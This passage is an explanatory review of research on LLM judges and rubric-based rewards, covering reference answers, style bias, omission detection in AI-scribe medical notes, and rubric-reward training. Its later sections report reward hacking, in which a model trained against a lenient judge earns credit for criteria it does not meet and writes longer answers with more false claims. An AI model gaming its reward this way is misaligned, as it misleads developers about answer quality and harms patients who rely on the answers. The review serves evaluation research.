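Some benchmarks, such as Arena-Hard-Auto, have the judge write its own answer before it compares the others. Krumdick and colleagues also tested this, using pairs of answers in which one was correct and one was not. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer, but fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it couldn't. None of the five judges improved on questions they had got wrong. A judge's own answer adds no evidence, and if it is wrong, the judge compares the other answers with a mistake.

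The researchers also edited the expert references to make them wrong while keeping their style. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average agreement (kappa) was 0.69 with the original references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the wrong ones. A judge that strictly followed a wrong reference would fail almost every answer, which would put kappa near zero. The judges did a little better, mostly because they claimed that an answer matched the reference when it didn't. Sometimes, though, a judge noticed that the reference was wrong and overruled it.

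Wrong references also occur outside experiments. MT-Bench came with reference answers from GPT-4, and 15 of the 40 that the researchers checked had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. It may be enough for people to verify a model's answer, which takes much less work than writing one from scratch. GPT-4o references that people had checked gave an agreement of 0.61, not clearly different from the 0.69 for expert references.

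This study shows that giving judges a reference can fix the correctness scores themselves. It doesn't show how much influence style would have lost in a weighted total, because the judges marked only correctness. Compression and halo could each produce a kappa near zero, and in both cases the reference gives the judge better evidence. For a question like the telephone lease, the reference comes close to a keyed criterion, because the judge mostly has to look for $7,875.

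### Research ideas judged alongside related papers

A direct test of style needs the same content in several styles. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, took research ideas from 600 papers at two machine-learning conferences and used a language model to write variants, which gave 15 versions of each idea. Five versions changed only the presentation, for example by adding a grand vision or overconfident claims. Three changed the substance by removing supporting detail, introducing logical flaws or adding useful content. Four changed both, such as a flawed idea in confident language. The other three were the original text, a paraphrase and a plain version.

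LLM judges scored the versions for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. They had either no background material, papers from a fixed collection in the same field, or the 50 papers that a search ranked as most relevant to the idea. They saw only the titles and abstracts of these papers.

To measure the effect of style, the researchers compared each restyled version with the plain one and subtracted the same comparison for the paraphrase:

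style shift = average of | (J_styled − J_plain) − (J_paraphrase − J_plain) |

J is the judge's score. The plain version's score cancels out, so the style shift is the average distance between the scores of a restyled idea and a paraphrased one. Because it ignores direction, it measures how unstable the scores are and can't show whether the judge prefers fancy prose. It also includes any random variation in how the judge scores similar texts.

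The other two measures are percentages. *Substance recognition* is how often the version with better substance got the higher score. The *conflict* measure is how often a strong idea in plain language beat a weak one in impressive language. Ties count as failures in both, so a judge that gave every version the same score would get zero, not 50 percent.

The table averages the published figures for the four general-purpose judges. It also gives the averages without Llama-3.1-8B, whose scores followed a very different pattern from the other judges' scores.

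| Measure | No papers | Papers from the field | Papers on the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style shift, four judges | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Style shift, without Llama | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Substance recognition, four judges | 54% | 53% | 44% |
| Substance recognition, without Llama | 71% | 61% | 55% |
| Strong plain idea beats weak impressive one, four judges | 58% | 55% | 53% |
| The same, without Llama | 77% | 70% | 63% |

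The retrieved papers more than halved the overall effect of style, mostly because Llama's style shift dropped from 1.35 to 0.17. Llama still recognised better substance only 11 percent of the time with the papers, compared with 2 percent without them, so its steadier scores were hardly more useful.

With the retrieved papers, DeepSeek-V3.2's style shift fell from 0.49 to 0.20, but its substance recognition also fell, from 76 to 40 percent. This looks like compression, which weakens the response to both style and substance. Ji and colleagues warn about this effect, which they call score collapse. The clearest case is OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, which had a style shift of 0.08 with papers from the field and recognised better substance zero percent of the time.

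The smaller differences in the table are unreliable. The reported standard errors match the formula for a variance based on 100 comparisons. The actual standard error would be the square root of that variance, or about 5 percentage points for a rate near 50 percent. DeepSeek's fall is far too large to be chance, but a difference of 5 or 10 points for a single judge could be.

#### Papers that don't bear on the flaw

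These results count less against the value of evidence than they seem to, because the judges received evidence about novelty and the test mostly measured other criteria. Fifty abstracts about related work can help a judge decide whether an idea is new, but they probably can't help it see that an argument contradicts itself or that the method is missing, since those defects are in the text of the idea. The judges also received the same papers with every version of an idea, and the flawed version was about as novel as the plain one.

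Part of the style shift is also legitimate. Clarity had the largest shift of the five criteria, at 1.19 for judges without extra help, and a wordy version of an idea may be less clear. If the five criteria count equally, leaving out clarity would reduce the overall shift from 0.57 to about 0.41. The restyling may also have changed the substance or quality of some ideas. Human annotators thought that the most hyped version kept the original substance in 87.5 percent of the pairs they checked, and the same quality in 82.5 percent.

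Ji and colleagues had more success with a small model that labels each text's style and specifies what the judge should disregard. Averaged over the three settings, it raised substance recognition from 50 to 76 percent and success in the conflict cases from 55 to 90 percent, while the style shift fell only from 0.57 to 0.50. Asking the judge to think about style raised those rates only to 55 and 57 percent. However, the labels might also reveal which idea was worse, if the small model learned to recognise the typical wording of deliberately hollow or flawed versions.

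### Consultation notes with one fact missing

The next study avoids the problem of irrelevant evidence, because everything the judge needed was in a transcript. AI scribes are programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of all errors in three published audits of such notes. The researchers, from the evaluation company Composo, wanted to know whether LLM judges can catch such omissions.

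The researchers couldn't use the clinicians' notes in public datasets as a standard because, according to their models, all 98 differed from the transcript in at least one important way. So they had a model list the facts in each transcript, checked the lists with other models, and repaired the notes to match. Then they made copies of the repaired notes and planted a single error in each. In the main test, 293 copies were missing a fact, such as a drug allergy, and 202 had an added or altered one.

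Judges in all eight designs read the transcript and the note. The designs differed in whether the prompt asked only if the transcript supported the note or also if anything important was missing, whether the judge gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it judged each note once or eight times. The main measure is the share of pairs in which the flawed note scored below its clean counterpart, counting a tie as half, so a coin flip would get 0.50.

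The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Even the four designs that included a question about missing information scored only 0.54 to 0.63. The other four had no such question, so it is unsurprising that the lowest score was among them.

In practice a judge has to assess each note without a clean version to compare it with. One judge that gave a single yes-or-no verdict on accuracy and completeness flagged 40 percent of the notes with an omission and 32 percent of the clean ones. The design that did best on pairs, which averaged eight scores, flagged 8.3 percent of the notes with an omission and 6.5 percent of the clean ones.

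The judges were good at noticing details that differed from the transcript but bad at noticing facts that had been left out. Lack of evidence can't explain this, because the transcript contained every missing fact. The judges also can't have ignored the transcript, or they would have missed more of the altered details.

#### Rewording the question

Fox and colleagues tried the changes most developers would try first. They asked about completeness, used a score and averaged eight answers. Each change helped slightly with pairs, but none produced a usable detector. Asking about completeness raised both detection and false alarms, which suggests that it made the judge more likely to flag any note.

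One change of wording did slightly better. When another judge was explicitly told to report omissions, it flagged 25.6 percent of the flawed notes, up from 13.1 percent. False alarms stayed at 12.1 percent, above the 10 percent that the researchers considered tolerable. The researchers also had a program rewrite the prompts. Its best prompts did better on the notes used to select them, but the gains disappeared on new notes.

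Splitting the verdict into general criteria didn't help either. G-Eval, a common method that scores several broad qualities separately, got 0.57 on omissions. A separate line for completeness doesn't necessarily make the judge look for gaps, because it only repeats the open question of whether anything is missing.

### Turning an open question into keyed criteria

A judge checking a note for false statements can compare each statement with the transcript. If the note lists a penicillin allergy, the judge knows to search the transcript for it. An omitted allergy leaves no statement to check, so to answer the single question "Is anything important missing?", the judge has to start from the transcript, decide which of dozens of details belong in the note, and look for each one there.

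To fix this, the researchers separate these steps. One call lists the medically important facts from the transcript, about 39 per note, without access to the note itself. A second stage removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity. The judge then records whether each fact appears in the note.

In this report's terms, the first two stages convert a grounded criterion into keyed ones. "Is the note complete?" becomes "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" and about 37 similar questions. In the same way, a lay grader could easily check whether a diabetes reply lists the warning signs of ketoacidosis. A model wrote the key for the medical notes, which was possible because the transcript contained the answers. In a test on consultations whose authors had written down the facts in advance, the model recovered 646 of the 650 facts.

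The table compares designs on the same set of pairs.

| What the judge did | Added or altered content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Checked only for support in the transcript (four designs) | 0.88–0.94 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Checked for support and completeness (four designs) | 0.79–0.94 | 0.54–0.63 |
| Scored several general qualities | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Answered a checklist of about 25 items from the transcript | 0.74 | 0.65 |
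| Checked about 62 facts, with no audit of the list | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Checked an audited list of facts graded by severity | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Listed and checked facts within one call, with room to reason | 0.98 | 0.67 |

The last row is one of the automatically written prompts. It had the judge list the facts and then check them, but it worked poorly until the researchers let the model reason at length before answering. Two methods arrived at the same procedure, which is some evidence that the procedure matters more than the wording.

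A further experiment tested the effect of the list separately from the effect of checking each fact. On a smaller set of notes, a judge that gave one overall score got 0.57 on omissions. It got 0.63 when the list of facts was added to its prompt and it still gave one score. A judge that gave a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list got 0.79. The list by itself therefore accounts for about 30 percent of the gain, though that figure depends on a single run. Most of the gain seems to come from making the judge give a verdict on each fact.

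More reasoning was a partial substitute. It raised the plain judge's score from 0.57 to 0.67, and to 0.70 when it also had the list. But judges that reasoned more also got better at spotting added and altered content, so the gap between the two kinds of error didn't close.

#### One missing fact among thirty-eight

The separate verdicts still have to be combined into a decision about the whole note, and simply averaging them loses much of the information. If a note should contain 38 facts and one is missing, its average score falls by only 2.6 percentage points. Clean notes averaged 95.3 percent rather than 100 because the checks made some mistakes on them, and notes with an omission averaged 92.9 percent. Because an average counts every fact equally, a missing allergy lowered the score about as much as a missing remark about sleep.

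Fox and colleagues instead flagged any note that lacked a fact graded as critical. On the smaller set, this rule caught 20.6 percent of the notes with an omission, at a false-alarm rate of 2.1 percent. Averaging the same verdicts caught 7.6 percent at that false-alarm rate.

On the full set, the rule caught 24.6 percent of the notes with an omission and falsely flagged 2.7 percent of clean notes. The single long call caught 36.9 percent and falsely flagged 6.2 percent, and it cost about 5 cents per note, compared with 45 for the rule. But the rule names the missing fact, while the single call returns only a score below 10. Both are much better than the original judges, but they still miss most of the flawed notes.

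Both methods did poorly when a fact's main statement was missing but the note restated the fact elsewhere. The rule caught none of these 57 cases and the single call caught 4. Some of these cases may not be serious failures, since a doctor who reads the whole note will usually find the fact.

The rule also requires whoever writes the key to judge which facts are critical. Flagging notes that lacked a merely supporting fact would have raised detection to 59 percent but false alarms to 36 percent, because good notes leave many details out. A physician among the researchers graded ten of the facts that had triggered a flag, without seeing the model's grades. The physician called only one critical at first, and six after reviewing the context.

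#### Real notes, and whether the benchmark favours the method

This method has an advantage on the benchmark because the researchers built the test by listing facts from transcripts, and their detector does the same, partly with the same models. They respond that the simpler method that checked about 62 facts, which had its own prompts, did equally well on pairs. They also had the physician review ten notes on which the detector and the best of the eight original designs disagreed, and the physician sided with the detector every time. These judgments are encouraging but weak evidence, because the physician had helped design the study and reviewed only disagreements.

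A test on 261 notes from commercial scribes is more informative. The rule flagged 51.7 percent of the notes with a verified omission, but also 22.4 percent of the notes in which an earlier review had found no errors. The single call flagged 85.1 and 44.2 percent, respectively. Some of these false alarms are probably real omissions that the earlier review missed, so the false-alarm rates are upper limits. Still, a hospital couldn't adopt the benchmark's thresholds unchanged. With a stricter threshold, the single call caught 32.2 percent of the flawed notes with a false-alarm rate of 5.2 percent, compared with 29.9 percent and 9.8 percent for the original judge.

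#### Physicians catch omissions as often as other errors

Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions, and about the same share of the objective errors. This suggests that a missing fact isn't harder to notice simply because there is nothing to point at.

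This makes the difficulty look like a weakness of language models. Earlier research on the AbsenceBench benchmark supports this. It found that models are much worse at spotting deletions than insertions, even when they can see both versions of a text, and suggested that a model's attention mechanism has nothing to attend to where text is missing. The weakness also varies between models. A judge from Google's Gemini family, using one of the original prompts, flagged 19.9 percent of the notes with omissions, with a false alarm rate of only 2.1 percent. That is close to what the fact-checking rule achieved with the main judge. However, the Gemini model could not run with its reasoning switched off, so part of its lead may come from reasoning.

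The comparison with physicians is loose, however. The physicians reviewed messages rather than consultation notes, and they had no source document. The LLM judges did well on altered details because they could compare each statement with the transcript. Physicians with a transcript might also have caught many more altered details than omissions. Training may also teach physicians what a message about a new prescription should cover, which would give them the key that the judge lacked. A study that gave physicians the same transcripts and notes would help settle this, but Fox and colleagues didn't run one.

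#### What a list of facts can't catch

Checking a note for listed facts can miss content the scribe invented. If a scribe adds a made-up physical examination to the note of a telephone call, the note still contains every fact on the list and loses no points. The audited list scored 0.66 on added or altered content, while the best of the original designs scored 0.94. Any rubric made mostly of criteria that check whether facts are present has the same weakness. Fox and colleagues therefore recommend running a second judge that checks the note's statements against the transcript.

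## Training a model against a rubric that mostly rewards what an answer contains

When a checklist used for grading misses invented content, one bad note gets a good score. The same mistake matters more in training, because developers use the scores to change how a model writes, and whatever earns points becomes more common in its answers.

### From a checklist to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the higher-reward attempts more likely. For mathematics and programming, software can compute the reward by checking the final answer or running tests. Software can't check advice about a feverish child this way. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed using a *rubric reward* instead, which is computed from an LLM judge's verdicts on a rubric's criteria.

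Before training, a strong language model writes a separate rubric for each question, working from a reference answer. Training then repeats three steps:

1. The model in training writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. An LLM judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on every criterion for each answer, and a formula turns the verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1.
3. An algorithm called GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for the 16. It then adjusts the model so that answers like the above-average ones become more likely and answers like the others less likely.

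The formula is a normalised weighted sum:

reward = (w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + …) / (w_1 + w_2 + …)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. A rubric can word a fault as something to avoid, so that an answer without it earns points.

One of the published rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table shows scores for two imagined answers: a safe one that recommends 150 mEq and explains why, without any calculation, and a dangerous one that works through the formula and recommends all 780.

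| Criterion (weight) | Safe answer | Dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula (5) | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq (5) | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial (4) | Yes | No |
| Shows the steps, then the adjusted dose (3) | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values (3) | No | Yes |
| Interprets the base deficit, a measure of the acidity (2) | No | Yes |
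| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning (1) | Yes | No |
| Reward | 10/23 = 43% | 10/23 = 43% |

The two answers earn equal rewards, although the dangerous one recommends five times the right dose. In their own experiments with the weighted sum, Gunjal and colleagues replaced such weights with 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for "pitfalls" (faults to avoid). With these weights, the safe answer scores 49 percent and the dangerous one 38 percent. Without the pitfall in the last row, the dangerous answer would score 45 percent and the safe one 39 percent.

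The third step uses only the differences among the 16 answers, so training follows effective weights, not nominal ones.

The best version of the method scored up to 31 percent higher on HealthBench than a model trained on a judge's overall ratings from 1 to 10. In a separate test, the score was 37.2 percent with or without the pitfalls. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls, which a language model had written, weren't specific enough, because writing good ones requires anticipating a model's most common or most serious mistakes.

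### Credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet

Three of the same Scale AI researchers later helped study *reward hacking*, in which reward rises without a matching rise in the quality it should measure. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes. The judge may credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or it may correctly apply a rubric that leaves out important faults.

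The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on 19,800 science questions. In each field, one training run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

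To measure the judge's mistakes, the researchers looked at criteria that it credited at one checkpoint but had not credited 25 training steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

| Training judge | Field | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate |
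|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in the weak judge's medical run, about two thirds of the new credit went to criteria that no panel member judged to be met. Some of this credit comes from the judge's random mistakes rather than from anything the model learned, which may be why the share started at 39 percent. The share can also rise because real improvements become rarer while the random mistakes continue.

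The panel's own scores are stronger evidence. In the same run, they rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's scores kept rising almost to the end. HealthBench scores peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of their gain. With the strong judge, HealthBench scores rose higher and stayed there. Exploitation grew the same way under the weak judge in versions of the model with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so a small model's limitations don't explain it.

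GPT-5.4 described the reason for each of 53,447 mistaken credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds. The examples here apply these three kinds to the diabetes replies.

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36 percent).** The criterion requires both the autoimmune cause and the need for lifelong insulin, and the judge accepts the cause alone.
- **Treating something implied as stated (35 percent).** The criterion requires a warning against stopping insulin, and the judge infers one from the remark that the patient will need insulin for life.
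- **Loose matching (29 percent).** The criterion requires an immune attack on the beta cells, and the judge accepts any discussion of beta cells.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. Lack of evidence can't explain most of them, because the criterion already states what to look for. Loose matching is especially damaging because it could let the false reply about sugary food meet a keyed criterion too.

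The panel is an imperfect standard, too. The researchers compared its members' verdicts with those of medical experts in about 3,200 cases, using other answers. They used a score that combines performance on met and unmet criteria, where 100 is perfect. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, the strong training judge 80.2 and the weak one 76.3. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their exploitation rates as lower bounds, because the panel's rejections must be unanimous. But the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of its 15 to 21 percent exploitation rate may be due to the panel's mistakes.

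They also found a warning sign that can be measured without a judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely the same model was to write those answers without it. In the weak judge's runs, this gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores stopped improving. However, the gap measures how far the model is from writing answers tailored to the rubric, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, while the answers got worse in other ways.

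### Better rubric scores, worse answers

To examine the second cause, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the original model and the one trained on medical questions under the strong judge. The panel compared answers to 500 test questions, once with the rubrics and once without. It preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions with the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent without them. Both methods produced a majority winner on 432 questions, and on 304 of those the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it.

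The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubrics.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three judges agreed on the direction of the main changes. The other runs also ended with lower overall ratings than the original model. With a better training judge, ratings fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

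The factual correctness scale counts false claims, with a 5 meaning one or two and a 3 meaning three or four. Taken literally, the fall of 0.85 in factual correctness is slightly less than one extra false claim per answer, and the answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. A further analysis followed 200 questions through eight stages of training. As answers met more presence criteria, they contained more claims (a correlation of .44) and more false claims (.20), but the share of claims that were false hardly changed (−.01).

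So the model seems to have made more errors because it made more statements, not because each statement was more likely to be wrong. That is still bad for a patient who acts on a wrong statement, but it is a different problem from a model that has learned to favour falsehoods.

### Judges with other instructions

Mahmoud and colleagues call the second method "rubric-free", but its judges also had criteria. Their prompt defined the first five qualities in the table, two of which directly penalise padding. The judges had to pay special attention to false claims and score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The comparison is therefore between a long list of specific criteria and a short list of general ones. The general list seems closer to what most patients want, but its wording made long answers with mistakes likely to lose.

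The general list also included factual correctness, a grounded criterion, but the judges had no medical sources to check against. They probably have far more medical knowledge than a model with seven billion parameters, so they could have caught many of its errors without sources. They may also have wrongly treated some true claims as doubtful, especially in longer answers, which contain more claims.

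Studies of judges' general preferences about length disagree, so they don't settle the matter. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, found that ten of twelve judges favoured longer answers more often than people did. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports the same tendency in most of its models but a preference for concise answers in Claude Sonnet 4. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) audited 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in *Reliability without Validity* and found almost no link between length and verdict, though they used a single prompt. A preference for longer answers would have helped the trained model, so it can't explain why the original won. The greater worry is a bias against length, which the prompt may have created.

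Physicians could settle much of this by comparing a sample of answers from the trained and original models, ideally including some of the trained model's answers cut to the length of the original's. In the study, experts marked individual criteria on other models' answers, but no human compared the trained model with the original.

### What the training rubrics contained

The training rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection of about 110,000 questions with criteria written by language models. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 of these questions. The last column shows each category's share of the total gain, calculated from its weight and its change in scores.

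| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met by original model | Met by trained model | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | 6% |
| Lists certain items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | 24% |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | 45% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 22% |
| Follows a style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 5% |
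| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | 1% |
| Avoids something prohibited | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −2% |
| Other | 1.1% | 19.7% | 24.4% | 0% |

The first five rows are presence criteria, which together carry 90.2 percent of the weight. Criteria about correctness and prohibitions carry 8.6 percent. In HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote, the shares are 76.1 and 22.5 percent.

Almost half the weight is on specific facts, which a model has to state correctly to earn the points, so this imbalance isn't mainly a preference for style over facts. The trained model stated those facts correctly more often, which is a real improvement. The problem is false statements elsewhere in the answer that no other criterion mentions, because normally only the 3.6 percent of the weight for correctness would cover them. A yes-or-no criterion can also penalize an answer only once. If an answer already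 fails "contains no incorrect statements" because of one error, it loses no further points for a second or third. The original model already failed the correctness criteria almost two thirds of the time.

A model can earn points easily by adding safety disclaimers. They carry 8.4 percent of the weight but produced 22 percent of the gain, probably because one sentence about consulting a doctor fits almost any medical answer.

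The table also shows that scores on the correctness criteria improved slightly, by 2.9 points, even though the ratings of factual correctness fell. The criteria may have covered narrower mistakes than the ratings did. There may also have been a halo effect, because each judge marked the whole rubric in one call and its view of the other criteria could have influenced its marks for correctness.

### Why faults are harder to list

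A rubric's author can take a good reference answer and turn each useful point into a criterion. For the diabetes question, the list might include the immune attack, the need for insulin and the warning signs of ketoacidosis. The reference answer doesn't list the possible faults, so the author has to think of each wrong claim and write a separate criterion for it. A reply could blame type 1 diabetes on sugar, stress, laziness or a vaccine, recommend any of a large number of useless supplements, or give the wrong dose of any drug.

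A rubric writer can prohibit specific errors or false statements in general. Specific prohibitions are easy to apply but miss most errors, while a general one covers them all but requires the judge to have evidence or expertise. Writers seldom face this choice with criteria that reward including a fact, because the reference answer supplies both the fact and the wording.

Judges also seem to be worse at marking faults. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried adding penalties to their medical rubrics in *RubricHub*, and the trained model's HealthBench score fell from 66.2 to 63.2. They attributed the drop to the judge's low accuracy on negative criteria and kept only positive weights. That was reasonable given the result, but most of HealthBench's weight is on criteria that reward what an answer contains, so its scores may understate the value of penalties.

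Rubric authors can list more faults if they deliberately look for them. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, predicted how models would go wrong before testing any. Of its 1,131 mandatory criteria, 28 percent check whether an answer avoids a specific trap. This works best when a task has an obvious trap, which a general health question may not have. *Rubricon* (2026) looks for gaps in an existing rubric by using a deliberately weak answer that satisfies it. A reviewer who hasn't seen the rubric lists the answer's faults, and a language model turns the valid ones into criteria. According to Rubricon's instructions, some faults may be peculiar to that one answer, so the search can find gaps but doesn't show that few remain.

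### Was the mix of criteria to blame?

Mahmoud and colleagues caution that their evidence is correlational. Presence scores, length and false claims rose together during training, but the researchers didn't train a second model on a more balanced rubric.

Their check on HealthBench questions adds less than it seems to. The trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points there, and they describe the weaker effects as consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But those rubrics weren't used in training, and the judges who gave these ratings didn't see them. Length may be a better explanation, since answers grew 1.7 times longer on HealthBench questions and 2.8 times longer on the other medical questions.

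They also trained only one model for each combination of field and judge, so chance could have affected any single result. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the medical result, because *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in medicine in three separate runs. It did not find the reversal in writing or dialogue, and it attributes the medical reversal to adding up the criteria.

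In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated the medical experiment with the same small model and questions but a different training judge. They also tested two changes to the rubrics. In one, a language model raised the weights of criteria about faults. In the other, they added two general criteria to each rubric, one against unnecessary content and one against factual errors.

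| Training | Rubric score | Wins against the original model | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Standard rubric reward | 35.7% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on faults | 36.4% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |

The original model won even more clearly than before, perhaps because the trained model's answers were now almost four times as long. GPT-5.4 chose the winners using the same prompt that Mahmoud and colleagues used, so the repeat confirms the training's effect but shares any bias in that prompt.

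Neither change helped much, which is evidence against the simplest explanation, that faults had too few points. But the new weights may still have been too small. If faults start with 8.6 percent of the total weight, tripling their weight raises their share to only about 22 percent. Adding weight also has no effect on faults that no criterion mentions.

The update step may also have limited both changes. If all 16 answers to a question contain at least one error, they all fail a general criterion against errors, and an answer with one error gets no advantage over an answer with ten. Raising the criterion's weight makes no difference in that case, which is one reason to count errors sentence by sentence, as some redesigned rewards do.

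## Reward formulas meant to stop coverage from paying for errors

In a weighted sum, an error lowers the score by a fixed amount, which a reply can offset by meeting other criteria. Suppose a rubric for the diabetes question has 20 criteria worth one point each, one of which is that the reply must not tell the patient to stop insulin. A reply that gives this advice loses one point but can gain two by mentioning eye checks and foot care. If the penalty were tripled, four such mentions would still outweigh it.

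Several research groups proposed other formulas in 2026. Most of these formulas only combine a judge's verdicts in a new way. This can stop extra content from making up for an error the judge noticed, but not for one the judge missed.

### What a weighted sum pays for

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured how edits to an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases changed the reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a rubric item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, and recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3. These last two changes are smaller than the 1.1-point rise from a paraphrase with the same meaning, so they are about as small as noise.

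These rubrics have about 30 criteria, so each criterion is worth roughly 3 points, and naming one item must have earned credit for about two criteria. The judge may have given some of that credit because it matches too loosely, which a new formula wouldn't fix.

The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on this reward. Its coverage of HealthBench's criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness score, based on a separate set of physician-written criteria, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Those criteria cover, for example, whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

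### Criteria that have to hold together

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria for each question into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

reward = (W_1 g_1 + W_2 g_2 + …) / (W_1 + W_2 + …)

The grouped rule awards a group's total weight only if a reply meets every criterion in the group. For example, 12 equally weighted criteria might form three groups of four, on the cause of diabetes, its treatment and its warning signs. A reply that meets three criteria in each group gets 75 percent from a weighted sum and nothing from the grouped rule. A reply that meets every criterion on treatment and warning signs but none on the cause gets 67 percent from both, so it scores higher than the first reply only under the grouped rule.

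ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short paragraph and adds a failure clause, which names something, such as delaying urgent care, that fails the whole group. The table compares ProRubric with other rewards. Each trained result is an average of three runs.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
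| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for groups | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

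Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shorter answers and heavier weights recovered almost none, and extra weight on faults also failed in the experiment by Ryu and colleagues. But every trained model in the table stayed far below the untrained one. ProRubric still adds up the groups, so success in one can make up for failure in another. Its answers were also three times as long as the original model's.

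The last row fits poorly with the theory behind ProRubric. A judge that read the whole checklist and gave one score from 1 to 10 did just as well, even though it was free to let extra content offset an error. Partial credit also did no worse than the strict rule. But in all these versions the judge gave one verdict for each group or answer instead of one for each criterion, so it could mark down a bloated answer by its own standards. A cleaner test of the formula would have kept the separate verdicts and multiplied them within each group.

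The measure is itself uncertain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored both appropriateness and coverage, and it agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with each other (0.62 versus 0.65). When judges compared whole answers without a rubric, DeepSeek preferred ProRubric's answers to the untrained model's in about two thirds of the decided pairs, while GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model's in 80 percent.

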